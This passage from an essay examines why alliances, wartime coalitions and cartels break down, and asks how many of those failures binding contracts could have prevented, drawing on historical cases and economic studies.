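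States sometimes seem to suffer little for breaking a promise. Storm's list records that Kenya violated its defence pact with Ethiopia by staying out of the 1977–78 war with Somalia. The list shows the two states in a defence pact again when Ethiopia fought Eritrea twenty years later, and it records another violation. There is some evidence, however, that violations can do lasting damage. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, a review of research on reputation, Douglas Gibler found in 2008 that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances.

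### The dispute over democracies

If democracies kept their word more reliably, their institutions might partly substitute for a binding contract. Voters could punish a leader who broke a promise, and permanent officials could keep policy steady when leaders changed. Kurt Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies last considerably longer than other alliances, and Leeds found that democracies violate fewer of their treaties in war.

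Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in 2004. They argued that elections and interest groups make a democracy's policy less stable, and found that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene in their allies' wars. They also argued that states sign formal treaties when they don't expect informal understandings to hold. If so, treaties exist partly because of commitment problems, and researchers who study them are looking at relationships in which trust was already in doubt.

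These studies measured different things. Gaubatz measured how long alliances lasted, Gartzke and Gleditsch whether states intervened, and Leeds whether they did what the treaty required. A state that promises only to stay neutral can keep its promise without intervening. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, argued that democratic leaders foresee how much a violation would hurt them, so they write treaties they expect to be able to fulfil. They may therefore prefer limited or flexible promises. Democracies could then intervene less often than other states and still break fewer treaties, because they had promised less.

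More recent work gives domestic institutions a smaller role. Harrison's master's thesis, *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?*, examined treaties from 1816 to 1991 and found little support for existing theories of how democracies behave in alliances. Nieman and Gibler (2023), summarising their *Journal of Politics* article in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, report that reliability depends on the strategic situation and opportunities to renege rather than on domestic institutions. They point out that Poland raised its military budget by 60% after Russia invaded Ukraine, despite President Biden's pledge to defend all NATO territory.

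The result does not show that coalitions fail only because promises cannot be trusted or only because interests conflict. An opportunity to renege matters only where nobody can enforce the promise, but the strategic situation also determines whether an ally wants to fight. The result suggests that a state's record of keeping its promises is weak evidence of what it will do in different circumstances.

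### Would states have signed a binding treaty?

A binding contract would have prevented only those violations where both allies had been willing to sign it.

Suppose country A is considering a promise to defend country B, which has a 10% chance of being attacked. A will usually lose 5 by helping, but there is a one-in-five chance that A's situation will have changed by then and it will lose 30. B gains 20 from A's help in either case.

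Under an unbreakable promise, A would lose 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30) = 1 on average and B would gain 0.1 × 20 = 2, for a joint gain of 1. Under a looser promise, which both expect A to keep only when its loss from helping is 5 rather than 30, A would lose 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 on average and B would gain 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6, for a joint gain of 1.2. Both can do better with the looser promise if B gives A a little less in return for it. If B is attacked when A's loss from helping would be 30, A will stay at home and researchers will record a violation. The option of a binding contract would not have prevented this, because neither side wanted one.

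If A's help is instead worth 50 to B, which would otherwise lose its independence, the joint gain is 5 − 1 = 4 with the unbreakable promise and 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 with the looser one. Both would now choose the unbreakable promise if they could make it, so A's failure to appear results from a commitment problem. Whether a broken promise reflects a commitment problem therefore depends on whether the help was worth more to the partner than it cost the ally, and the data on alliances record neither amount.

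Governments have often chosen looser promises on purpose. After the Second World War and the Korean War, President Eisenhower deliberately avoided commitments that would limit his options, and Storm notes that the United States joined more than a third of its post-war defence alliances while he was in office. Almost all of its two-country treaties use the same vague wording as the one with Taiwan. In Taiwan's case, the vagueness was also meant to keep both Beijing and Taipei unsure whether the United States would intervene, so that neither would start a war.

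Other allies may not want an unbreakable promise either. *What Allies Want*, a study of the first Taiwan Strait crisis (1954–55), found that several American allies feared loyalty to Taiwan would drag everyone into a war. They urged the United States to restrain Taiwan.

Some states, though, have spent heavily to make their promises more believable. The United States kept as many as 193,000 soldiers in Europe after 1945, and NATO's members combined their forces in peacetime, which Long credits with making the alliance credible. Such assurances matter to states because an ally may not be reliable. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) points out that an unreliable ally can be worse than none, because a state expecting help may have cut its own military spending. In Leppo's dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, a partner's reliability influences how precisely states word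 a treaty and how closely they integrate their forces. States that fear abandonment can ask for more precise wording and closer integration, though closer integration also makes it harder to stay out of the partner's wars.

States can also break alliance treaties in peacetime. *Previous commitments & future promises* cites 2007 work by Leeds and Burcu Savun on states that ended alliances in violation of their terms before any war triggered their obligations. The compliance rates leave these cases out, so they understate how often states violate their treaties. A state that quits early may do less harm than one that fails to help in wartime, because its partner has time to find other help.

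Some recorded violations come from a commitment problem and others from a conflict of interest. The Soviet Union had a conflict of interest with its ally Hungary in 1956, when it violated their treaty by sending in troops. It would hardly have agreed beforehand to a contract that prevented it from doing so.

A state that signs an alliance treaty without meaning to fight is exploiting private information about its resolve. If the treaty were unbreakable, the state would refuse to sign, which would prevent the violation but also the alliance. External causes of violation should be rare in these data, because the war that tests an alliance is usually the event the allies had prepared for.

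Nobody can give a reliable range for the share of violations that binding contracts would have prevented, because the records show whether an ally fought but seldom what terms it would have accepted. If such contracts had prevented every violation, they would have saved at most about a third of the alliances tested by war according to Chiba and colleagues' estimate, or half according to Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's.

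## Withdrawal from coalitions during wars

A state that joins its ally's war may leave before the war ends, and only some of the possible motives for leaving come from a lack of trust.

Suppose two allies are fighting the same enemy, and each will gain 10 if both stay to the end. The enemy offers terms worth 12 to whichever ally quits first. An ally left to fight alone loses 20. If both quit at once, they have little to bargain with and get 2 each. Whatever the other does, each ally does better by quitting, so both quit and get 2. If both could make unbreakable promises to stay, each would get 10, so this is a pure commitment problem.

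Three years of losses may change the figures. One ally might now lose 15 by staying to the end, even with a loyal partner, but only 5 by quitting. That ally leaves because it is exhausted. A binding contract to stay would make it lose another 10, though its partner might gain more than that. Or the ally may already have captured the province it wanted and not want to fight for its partner's other aims. In all three cases, a historian would record a separate peace.

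### How often partners leave

*Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) covers 43 operations in which troops from at least two countries fought together. It excludes token contributions and the country that led each operation, which leaves 143 contributions by 62 countries.

A country counted as defecting if it pulled out its troops or changed their mission before the lead state did, and if historical evidence pointed to a disagreement between the two. Nineteen contributions, or 13%, ended this way. Partners that the lead state sent home, such as those the Soviet Union ordered out of Czechoslovakia in 1968, did not count as defecting.

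The definition requires a disagreement, so it favours cases in which partners wanted different things. For example, Rwanda and Uganda invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo together in August 1998 to overthrow its government. A year later their troops were fighting each other, because they backed different factions of the main rebel group and each wanted a larger zone of influence in the east.

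A country that changed its leader during an operation was about 10 percentage points more likely to defect. The risk was 47 points higher when the coalition intervened in another country's domestic dispute, and 24 points higher when it was neutral toward the local government. Countries far from the fighting were also more likely to leave. These estimates are uncertain because the fullest model uses 14 variables to explain only 19 defections.

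Pilster and his colleagues suggest three reasons why a new leader might leave a wartime coalition. The new leader may have different goals, be less optimistic about the war, or face less punishment for ending a war that someone else joined. The first reason is a conflict of interest. The third is closer to a commitment problem, because a successor would be punished less for breaking the promise than the leader who made it would be.

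Finland deliberately used the weakness of a promise that binds only the leader who makes it. In June 1944 it needed German weapons to stop a Soviet offensive, and President Risto Ryti promised Hitler in a personal letter not to make peace without Germany's consent. Germany would have liked a promise that bound Finland as a country, but Finland's leaders chose a personal letter to avoid giving one. Ryti resigned on 1 August. His successor, Gustaf Mannerheim, told the Germans that the letter did not bind him, and Finland signed an armistice with the Soviet Union in September.

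The coalition that occupied Iraq from 2003 lost a larger share of its members. Using monthly data on 37 partner states, Tago (2009), in *When Are Democratic Friends Unreliable?*, counted 16 that had withdrawn unilaterally, or about two in five. Countries were more likely to leave in months when they held elections, but a change of leader alone seemed to make no difference.

Spain's withdrawal from Iraq fits the idea that new leaders leave coalitions. José Zapatero promised during his campaign to bring home Spain's 1,300 soldiers, and he did so within two months of winning the March 2004 election. But the Netherlands, Japan and Denmark withdrew under the leaders who had sent their troops, and Poland stayed through several changes of prime minister. Poland planned in 2005 to remove its 1,500 soldiers by the following January, according to The American Prospect, but it did not leave until 2008.

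Counting exits also misses partners that stay in name only, though their cuts can leave a coalition much weaker. The Czech Republic first sent 300 soldiers to Iraq and had about 20 there by the middle of 2008, according to Cantir's dissertation on the coalition's breakdown. *Varieties of defection strategies from multinational military coalitions* defines defection more broadly, to include any unusual shedding of responsibilities that forces other partners to fill the gap.

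Probably few of the countries that left Iraq feared that another partner would leave first. The United States supplied most of the troops, so the other partners did not face defeat when the Dutch or Danish troops left. Fear of a partner leaving first should matter more when partners depend on each other and the war is going badly.

Alex Weisiger argued in *Exiting the Coalition* (2016) that states are more likely to abandon their coalition partners when they fight on separate fronts and when they face defeat. In *Speaking with one voice* (2022), Min studied two centuries of wars between states and found that coalition members' willingness to negotiate depended on their battlefield results and on how evenly they shared the fighting. A losing ally could leave because it is exhausted or because it expects its partner to give up, and these findings do not distinguish between the two motives.

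### Russia and the pledge of September 1914

A month after the First World War began, Britain, France and Russia signed a pledge in London on 5 September 1914 "not to conclude peace separately during the present war" (*Declaration between the United Kingdom, France, and Russia*, 1915). They also agreed that none of them would demand peace terms without the consent of the others. Japan and Italy joined the pledge in 1915.

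The pledge addressed the danger that Germany would offer one ally favorable terms to abandon the others. *Allies' Declaration*, a newspaper report from that week, reported that German newspapers had suggested Germany would punish France and then offer it very attractive terms. The Spectator thought it unthinkable that any of the three allies would betray its friends, but welcomed a signed promise as a way to frustrate German intrigue.

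Russia kept its word to its allies for more than three years. *Time* later quoted George Buchanan, Britain's former ambassador to Russia, as saying that Tsar Nicholas II never wavered in his loyalty to them. Buchanan was hardly a neutral witness, since he was answering a German claim that he had kept the Tsar from giving in. After the Tsar abdicated in March 1917, the new Provisional Government also sent the Allies a note saying that Russia would keep its pledges. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* records the demonstrations against the note that followed, and the resignations of Pavel Milyukov, the foreign minister, and Alexander Guchkov, the war minister.

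The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and ordered the army's acting commander, Nikolai Dukhonin, to seek an armistice. He refused, and they replaced him. A telegram from Petrograd in U.S. State Department records passed on a report that famine had begun on the northern front and that the army was desperate. The Bolsheviks also called for a general peace, but the Allies did not join the talks. On 3 March 1918, Russia signed a separate peace with Germany and its allies at Brest-Litovsk.

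The Treaty of Brest-Litovsk took away territory that held about a third of the Russian Empire's people. The Bolsheviks gained time to secure their hold on power, and Germany could move troops to France for its spring offensive. Britain and France no longer had an ally fighting Germany in the east. In *British War Aims*, Prime Minister David Lloyd George had admitted in January 1918 that if Russia's rulers acted without their allies, Britain had "no means of intervening to arrest the catastrophe".

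An unbreakable promise could have stopped Lenin from signing a separate peace with Germany, but it probably would not have kept Russia fighting, because the Russian army had collapsed. In February 1918, Russia's chief negotiator, Leon Trotsky, announced that Russia would stop fighting but would not sign a peace treaty, which is roughly what a government without an army would have to do if it were bound by such a promise. The Germans resumed their advance a week later, met little resistance, and demanded harsher terms.

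A binding promise might have been more useful to an earlier Russian government, but Lenin rejected the war's aims. Russia left the war because of exhaustion, revolution and a conflict of interest. There is little evidence that it left because it feared Britain or France would make a separate peace.

Romania had relied on Russian troops to hold much of its front, and their collapse left it almost surrounded. It agreed to an armistice in December 1917 and a peace treaty the following May. Romania would have had less reason to leave if Russia had been able and bound to fight on. But because Russia had already collapsed, this was not a case of two allies who could still fight each trying to leave before the other.

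### France in 1940

On 28 March 1940, Britain and France each promised not to negotiate or conclude an armistice or peace treaty without the other's consent. Germany attacked in May, and by mid-June it had taken Paris and driven most of the British army off the Continent.

France's prime minister, Paul Reynaud, asked Britain what it would do if France sought release from the pledge. On 16 June, the British cabinet agreed to let France ask for German terms, provided that the French fleet first sailed to British ports. It then set this offer aside and proposed a union of the two countries. French ministers did not take up the proposal, and Reynaud resigned. Marshal Philippe Pétain replaced him and sought an armistice the next day, and his government signed one on 22 June.

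The armistice stopped the fighting and left Pétain with a government in unoccupied France. Germany no longer had to fight a French government with an overseas empire. Britain lost its main ally and feared that Germany would seize the French fleet. On 3 July, the Royal Navy attacked French warships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed nearly 1,300 sailors.

A binding promise could not have saved the army in France, but it might have kept the French fleet and colonies in the war. The Dutch army had surrendered in May, but the Dutch government moved to London and fought on. Reynaud wanted a similar arrangement, in which the French army would surrender and the government would fight on from North Africa. General Maxime Weygand, the French commander, refused to surrender the army on those terms.

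How much France would have suffered by fighting on is hard to judge. Germany would probably have occupied the whole country two years earlier than it did, but the French Empire would have remained in a war that its side eventually won. The case for a commitment problem is stronger here than for Russia, because Britain badly wanted the French fleet and might have offered a lot in return for a promise it could rely on.

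Weygand and others also expected Britain to be defeated or seek terms within weeks, in which case holding out would have brought France nothing. A binding British promise to keep fighting might have eased part of this fear. Another part came from private information, since Britain's leaders knew more about their own resolve than the French did and had strong reason to exaggerate it. A contract also could not have shown whether Britain was strong enough to survive.

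### The Treaty of Chaumont

Earlier coalitions against France had broken up when members made separate peaces. Prussia, for example, left the war against revolutionary France in 1795, when it was more concerned with dividing Poland. By early 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had invaded France, but Napoleon won several battles in February and the Austrian commander asked for a truce. Napoleon also wrote to his father-in-law, Emperor Francis of Austria, hoping for a separate settlement.

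In March the four powers signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace, and Britain promised £5 million for the year, to be shared among the other three. They also agreed to defend the settlement for 20 years. The money gave the three another reason to stay, because a state that made its own peace could expect to lose its share.

The pledge held, but it only had to hold briefly, because the allies entered Paris on 31 March and Napoleon abdicated in April. He had also turned down their offer of peace with France's old borders, which removed the most likely reason for one of them to settle early. Austria might have gained from a deal that kept France strong enough to balance Russia, but after February the allies were winning again, and a joint victory offered it a say in the whole settlement.

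Once Napoleon had been defeated, the allies' interests diverged. In January 1815, Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Prussia and Russia, because they disagreed over Poland and Saxony. The four powers renewed their alliance when Napoleon returned in March. Making their 1814 alliance treaty unbreakable would have changed little that year, since the allies stayed in the war anyway. If they had signed such a treaty before the defeats of February 1814, however, it might have eased their suspicions of one another.

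### How common is the fear of leaving last?

In these cases, fear that a partner would leave first seldom explains an exit by itself. It may have contributed to France's exit in 1940, while Russia left mainly because of exhaustion and revolution. Germany's allies left in quick succession in 1918: Bulgaria signed an armistice on 29 September, the Ottoman Empire on 30 October and Austria-Hungary on 3 November. Each departure left the others more exposed, but all of them were already losing, and an unbreakable promise to stay would mostly have prolonged the defeat.

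The fear that an ally will make a separate deal may look rarer than it is because states take steps against it. They signed the pledges of 1814 and 1914 when they had this fear, and the pledges may have prevented some separate deals. Britain, France, Italy and Japan all kept the 1914 pledge until the armistice with Germany. We cannot tell how many would have left without it.

Conflict of interest appears to be the most common cause of recorded exits from the smaller operations since 1946, partly because Pilster and colleagues required evidence of a disagreement to count an exit. External causes, above all defeat by the enemy, matter more in the two world wars. Private information played some part in 1940. A pure commitment problem is hard to find in any of these cases.

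As with alliance treaties, the records seldom show what governments would have agreed to in advance, so we cannot estimate a range for the share of defections that contracts could have prevented. We can roughly estimate how many happened because new leaders dropped their predecessors' promises. Leaders changed during 33 of the 143 contributions, and the risk of defection was about 10 percentage points higher after a change. If leadership change caused that increase, it accounts for about three of the 19 defections, or roughly 17%. A contract that bound successors could have prevented those three only if the earlier leaders had been willing to sign it, and Ryti's letter shows that some would have refused.

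## Recorded causes of cartel breakdown

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high, usually by selling less or by dividing up customers. Economists have studied the histories of dozens of cartels and noted what ended each one, so the reasons they ended are better documented than they are for wartime coalitions.

### Why economists expected cheating

In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret cheating was the main threat to a cartel. Suppose five firms agree to charge £100 a tonne for cement that costs them £60 to make. Any of them could secretly offer a builder £95 and win the order. The others could do the same, so the price soon falls towards £60. This is a commitment problem, because all five would be better off if they could bind themselves to charge £100.

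As in Fearon's model of treaties, the temptation is weaker if the members expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose n firms share the profit equally. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit once and gets nothing afterwards, because the others stop cooperating. A firm that keeps its word gets 1/n of the profit in every period. If δ is what £1 of profit in the next period is worth today, keeping its word pays when

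(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ 1

This is the same as δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ must be at least 0.5 with two firms and at least 0.9 with ten. Larger cartels therefore need more patient members.

Edward Green and Robert Porter argued in 1984 that a price war may help keep a cartel going. A firm whose sales drop often cannot tell whether a partner has cheated or customers are simply buying less. If all the members cut prices for a while whenever this happens, none gains by cheating. A historian might then mistake each price war for a breakdown and count one long cartel as several short ones.

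If Stigler was right, cheating should account for most recorded breakdowns.

### What ended private cartels

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the evidence on private cartels, leaving out agreements between governments. Across the large samples it compares, the average cartel lifespan ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, but some lasted decades.

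Four of these samples, all of international cartels, include causes of breakdown. Paul Eckbo assembled two, James Griffin one and Suslow one. Levenstein and Suslow also gathered detailed histories of nineteen industries, such as beer, sugar, diamonds and railways, which contained fifty cartel episodes.

| Sample | Cartels | Cheating and disagreement | New competitors or substitutes | Wars and other outside shocks | Prosecution |
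|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 43.5% | 26.1% | 30.4% | – |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 58.6% | 41.4% | – | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | Counted under outside shocks |
| Suslow | 71 | 23.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% | 18.3% |
| Nineteen industry histories | 50 | Cheating under 10%, division disputes about 25% | Just over a third | About 15% | Just over 10% |

Griffin's figures add up to more than 100% because he listed several causes for some cartels. The last row adds up to less than 100% because some of the histories do not explain why the cartel ended, and some cartels were still running when their histories were written.

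In the four large samples, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for 24% to 59% of breakdowns. The category combines two different causes, so these figures support Stigler less than they appear to. Griffin, for example, counted both firms that secretly broke the agreement, which is a commitment problem, and firms that quarrelled openly over market shares, which is a dispute over division.

The industry histories are detailed enough to separate breakdowns caused by cheating from those caused by disputes over how to divide the gains. Only three of the fifty episodes ended because of cheating, and according to several histories, it was not a problem at all for the cartel they cover. Disputes over division affected almost every cartel and ended about a quarter of the episodes.

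New competitors were the most common cause of breakdown. High prices attract outsiders, and the longer a cartel lasts, the more time they have to build factories. Levenstein and Suslow recorded the cause as competition if the cartel fought the newcomer and cooperation broke down, and as a division dispute if the members invited the newcomer to join but could not agree on its quota.

### Cartels that prosecutors caught

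*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990. About 80% ended with action by the competition authorities. In 49 cases the authorities acted on a customer's complaint, a whistleblower's report, evidence from another investigation or some similar lead. In another 17, a member applied for amnesty, which meant confessing in the hope of avoiding punishment. Seven cartels ended mainly because outside competitors grew, six mainly because of cheating, and two for unknown reasons.

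A firm that confesses to the authorities betrays its partners more thoroughly than one that cuts its price. Levenstein and Suslow call the authorities in such cases "the instrument of the defecting firm". But firms often confessed to cartels that were already unprofitable. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, which had lost most of its effect on prices because the large producer Monsanto refused to join. It did not report another cartel whose two members controlled the entire world market for their product. Shell applied for amnesty over a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the members had met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. The methionine and wax cartels both ended in prosecution, but outside competition had already undermined the first and a dispute over dividing the gains had undermined the second.

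The share of cartels that end by collapsing on their own also depends on how active the police are. If 5% of cartels collapse each year and the police break up another 15%, a quarter of endings are collapses. Without the police, every ending would be a collapse, even though the cartels would be no more fragile.

Levenstein and Suslow used a competing-risk model to estimate separate hazard rates for prosecution and collapse. Each hazard rate is the chance that a cartel still operating will end that way in the next year. If prosecution ended a cartel in its sixth year, they treated it as having avoided collapse until then and dropped it from later years. They counted amnesty applications as collapses because a member had chosen to leave, which gave them 32 collapses.

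They then estimated how a cartel's features affected its hazard of collapse. A third of the cartels had a scheme for compensating members. Under such a scheme, a firm that sold 110 tonnes when its quota was 100 might have to buy 10 tonnes from a partner that had sold only 90. Cartels with a compensation scheme had 0.14 times the hazard of otherwise similar cartels. If a cartel without one had a 10% chance of collapsing in a year, a similar cartel with one would have about a 1.4% chance. The hazard was about four times as high in cartels whose members retaliated against suspected cheats as in otherwise similar cartels whose members did not.

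Compensation works because a firm gains little by overselling if it must compensate the other members. It also lets members correct an accidental imbalance without accusing anyone. Retaliation is usually a sign that something has already gone wrong. In the heating-pipe cartel, the industry leader, ABB, proposed terms that another member, Løgstør, refused. ABB reacted angrily, and prices in major markets fell by 20%. Levenstein and Suslow count this as punishment, but the firms were fighting over what the cartel's terms should be.

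The estimates do not prove that compensation schemes keep cartels alive, because long survival may explain why some cartels had schemes. Levenstein and Suslow recorded a scheme if a cartel used one at any point, and a cartel that lasted twenty years had more chances to set one up than a cartel that lasted two. The same bias should make retaliation look protective, so it cannot explain why retaliation was associated with a higher risk of breakdown.

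The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only 32 collapses. The reported statistics imply a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.6 for the true compensation multiplier. An earlier draft with 72 cartels, *Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), reported that cartels lasted longer if they divided up markets and broke up sooner in economic downturns. In the later version, neither dividing markets nor downturns had a clear effect on collapse, though dividing markets did protect cartels from prosecutors.

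### What the low count of cheating may hide

Cheating may be rare because cartels worked hard to prevent it. About 80% of the prosecuted cartels exchanged sales figures so that members could check on each other. Several European cartels hired a Swiss company, Fides, to collect each firm's figures and send back the totals. In seven of the nineteen industry histories, the firms sold all their output through a joint sales agency so that no member could secretly cut its price.

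Levenstein and Suslow conclude that successful cartels invest so much in their organisation that cheating becomes a secondary issue. The commitment problem was therefore common, but many cartels managed it. A binding contract would have saved these firms the cost of monitoring each other, but it would not have prevented many of the recorded breakdowns, because by then the cartel usually had other problems.

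Some commitment problems are also recorded as other causes of breakdown. Before the First World War, the American firm Dow and a group of German producers had agreed to divide the world market for bromine. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow for breaking the agreement, and Dow promptly began selling in regions reserved for them. Levenstein and Suslow cite this as a cartel that broke down at the start of a war. But Dow kept its word only as long as the Germans could retaliate, and an unbreakable promise would have kept it out of their markets.

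A cartel's breakdown can have several causes, as the citric acid cartel of the 1990s shows. Havell (2015) recounts in *Membership, Stability and Internal Institutions in European Cartels* that the small producer Jungbunzlauer cheated repeatedly and that the cartel was losing sales to firms in China. Its leaders already thought it was slowly ending. Then American investigators raided one of the members over a different cartel and found evidence of this one. Levenstein and Suslow recorded it as broken up by the authorities.

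Even the same researchers can describe a collapse in two ways. In their 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow wrote that a cartel in the pesticide aluminium phosphide collapsed within a year because a major producer refused to cooperate in raising prices. In the 2010 study they listed the same cartel among the six that ended through cheating, because one producer had charged much less than the target price. The collapse reflects a conflict of interest if the producer never accepted the price, but a broken promise if it accepted the price and then undercut the others.

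### Whether a contract would settle fights over quotas

Division disputes are the largest group whose cause is in doubt. Some happen only because nothing stops a member from reopening the agreement when conditions change.

Suppose two salt producers earn 100 a year in total if they cooperate and 20 each if they compete. They agree to take 50 each. One then finds a much cheaper source of salt, so that it would now earn 60 by competing, while the other would earn 10. They would still earn 30 more in total by cooperating. But the firm with the cheaper salt demands 70, the other doesn't believe its costs have fallen that far, and the cartel ends in what a researcher would record as a dispute over how to divide the profits.

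If neither firm had known at the start which of them would find the cheap salt, both might have signed a contract that fixed equal shares permanently. Each could then have counted on 50, compared with an average of 35 if the cartel broke up. The lack of a contract is therefore a cause of this failure, as it is when a firm cheats. But if one firm had already expected to find the salt, it would have refused to sign, and the dispute would have come earlier.

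Firms could also write a rule for changing the shares, but a rule that raises quotas with capacity gives each firm a reason to build plants that nobody needs. Around 1930, the American sugar refiners met weekly to adapt their agreement to new conditions, and they kept adding restrictions because members found new ways to compete.

A contract between a cartel's original members also cannot bind a newcomer. If a cartel ended because a new competitor demanded too large a quota, better promises among the original members would have made no difference.

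Havell's results suggest that a cartel may not need to bind every member. He studied cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 2001 and 2011, and found that those with more firms joining and leaving had a lower risk of breaking down. He thinks firms recognise when a cartel is strong enough to survive without them, and leave when it suits them. The firms that came and went were mostly small members of large cartels, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a major producer leaves.

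### Railways that could not stop cheating

Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that nineteenth-century American railway cartels failed because their members could not stop each other from cheating. A railway could secretly refund part of the published freight rate to a large customer, and its rivals would see only that they had lost the business.

Thomas Ulen disputed this account in 1979, and most later economists followed him. They studied the best-known railway cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, to learn what makes a cartel succeed. Levenstein and Suslow generally play down cheating, but they complain that MacAvoy's point has been lost. The three cartels of Midwestern railways in their collection lasted 1.7 years on average, which suggests that the railways had not solved the problem.

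MacAvoy and the historian Gabriel Kolko also argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator founded in 1887, used state power to achieve what the railways had failed to achieve by voluntary agreement. If they are right, enforcement removed the obstacle to cooperation. But a regulator can also set the terms it enforces, so the Commission may have resolved the railways' disputes about rates as well as their mistrust.

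The railway evidence suggests that the share of cartel breakdowns caused by cheating depends on the industry. It should be highest where firms negotiate prices in private with a few large customers. Cartels in such industries may also collapse too quickly to leave good records, in which case the industry histories understate how often cheating ends a cartel.

### Cartels that the law allowed

Until the late twentieth century many countries allowed cartels, and firms could openly write down whatever terms they liked. But in most of these countries the agreements could not be enforced in court. If a lack of enforcement causes most breakdowns, cartels should have done much better where courts upheld their contracts.

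*An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) examines 898 cartels from a Finnish government register that ran from 1959 to 1990. The member firms mostly had to police themselves. Former officials recalled only one case, in the early 1980s, in which a court awarded damages over a cartel contract. Parliament responded in 1988 with a law that voided penalties in such contracts. Some contracts sent disputes to private arbitration, but nobody knows how often the firms used it.

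Finnish cartels that gave each member a quota were more likely than those that only fixed prices to include contract clauses on monitoring, fines and settling disputes. Their members evidently worried about cheating and wanted something close to a binding contract. *Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2013), an earlier version of the research, covered 109 manufacturing cartels and reported that price-fixing cartels revised their contracts more often than others. The contracts are good evidence of what firms feared, but not of what ended their cartels.

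War and prosecution ended 43 of the 71 cartel agreements from 1920 to 1939 that Suslow studied. Cheating and disagreement ended 17 of the remaining 28 (61%), and new competitors ended the other 11. European law tolerated these cartels, but their contracts "were still self-enforcing", in Suslow's words as quoted by Hyytinen and colleagues. Cartels that set penalties for their own members lasted longer, but unstable demand affected how long cartels lasted more than the way the firms organised themselves did.

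A British government survey from the 1940s found that cartel agreements typically ran for three to five years, and that firms seldom renewed them without substantial changes to their organisation or penalties. The firms could have written longer agreements, so the short terms suggest that many of them preferred to keep the right to renegotiate, even at the risk of losing the cartel.

Germany gave cartels more legal support than most countries did. In 1897 its highest court upheld cartel contracts, so a firm that broke one could be sued. German firms also formed syndicates, which were cartels that sold through a joint agency. The potash industry, which mined salts for fertiliser, is one of the nineteen industries in Levenstein and Suslow's collection. Cheating is not recorded as a problem in its history, but disputes over terms are, and the industry went through eight cartels that lasted between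 one and twenty years. Some of these came before the court's decision, and others may have involved foreign firms beyond its reach, so potash is only a rough test of enforceable contracts.

The United States tried a similar policy between 1933 and 1935, when the government approved industry codes that had legal force and suspended the usual ban on price-fixing. Jonathan Baker found that steel producers under their code stopped treating an unexpected fall in demand as a sign of cheating. Pasta makers also had a code, but Barbara Alexander found that they still could not collude. The large firms, which had low costs, wanted a much lower price than the small firms, which had high costs.

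These cases suggest that enforcement prevents much of the cheating but not the fights over quotas and prices. They are too few to show how much longer enforceable cartels last.

### How many breakdowns a contract would have prevented

Most recorded breakdowns had an external cause, such as new competitors, war or prosecution. Conflicts of interest were the next most common cause, mainly disputes over how to divide the gains, and commitment problems were third. Private information is rarely recorded as a separate cause, though it must have contributed to some of the disputes, since firms hide their costs and sales from each other.

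Contracts would probably have prevented between 5% and 35% of cartel breakdowns. The low end counts only the breakdowns that researchers blamed on cheating, which were three of the fifty episodes in the industry histories (6%) and six of the 81 prosecuted cartels (7%). The high end assumes that contracts would also have prevented every division dispute. Cheating and disagreement together ended 62 of the 177 cartels in the four large samples (35%), although some cartels may appear in more than one sample. In the industry histories, the two causes add up to about 31%. Adding all 17 amnesty applications to the six cases of cheating gives 28% of the prosecuted cartels, which is within this range.

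The true share is probably in the lower half of this range. Some of the disputes were with newcomers whom no earlier contract could have bound, and the short British agreements suggest that many firms would have refused to fix their shares permanently. Cases like Dow's would raise the share, but it would take many of them to bring it near 35%. The range covers only cartels that formed and left a record.

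## How intergovernmental commodity agreements ended

Most private cartels had to police themselves, but governments that wanted to steady or raise the price of a raw material could sign a public treaty, write down each country's quota and hire staff to run the scheme. The World Bank counts nearly 30 such agreements in the 20th century. Around 2000, the UN's food agency, the FAO, reported that none still had working "economic clauses", the parts of a treaty that allow intervention in the market.

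Gilbert (1996) titled his review of the agreements *International Commodity Agreements: An obituary notice*, although the rubber agreement had not yet ended.

### Buffer stocks and export quotas

A buffer stock is a store of the commodity together with a fund for buying more. Suppose its managers must keep the price of tin between £90 and £110 a tonne. They buy when the price falls to £90 and sell when it reaches £110. If the price swings around £100, they earn £20 on each tonne and can go on indefinitely. But suppose new mines open and the price would settle at £70 if the managers stopped buying. They have to keep buying at £90. If they have £9,000, they can buy 100 tonnes before the money runs out. The price then falls to £70, and their tin is worth only £7,000.

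An export quota limits how much each country may sell abroad. If exporters sell 100 bags of coffee at $100 each, they earn $10,000. If they sell 90 and the price rises to $120, they earn $10,800. As in a private cartel, each member is tempted to sell more than its share. A buffer stock does not require members to hold back goods, but somebody has to pay for it.

### The tin agreement

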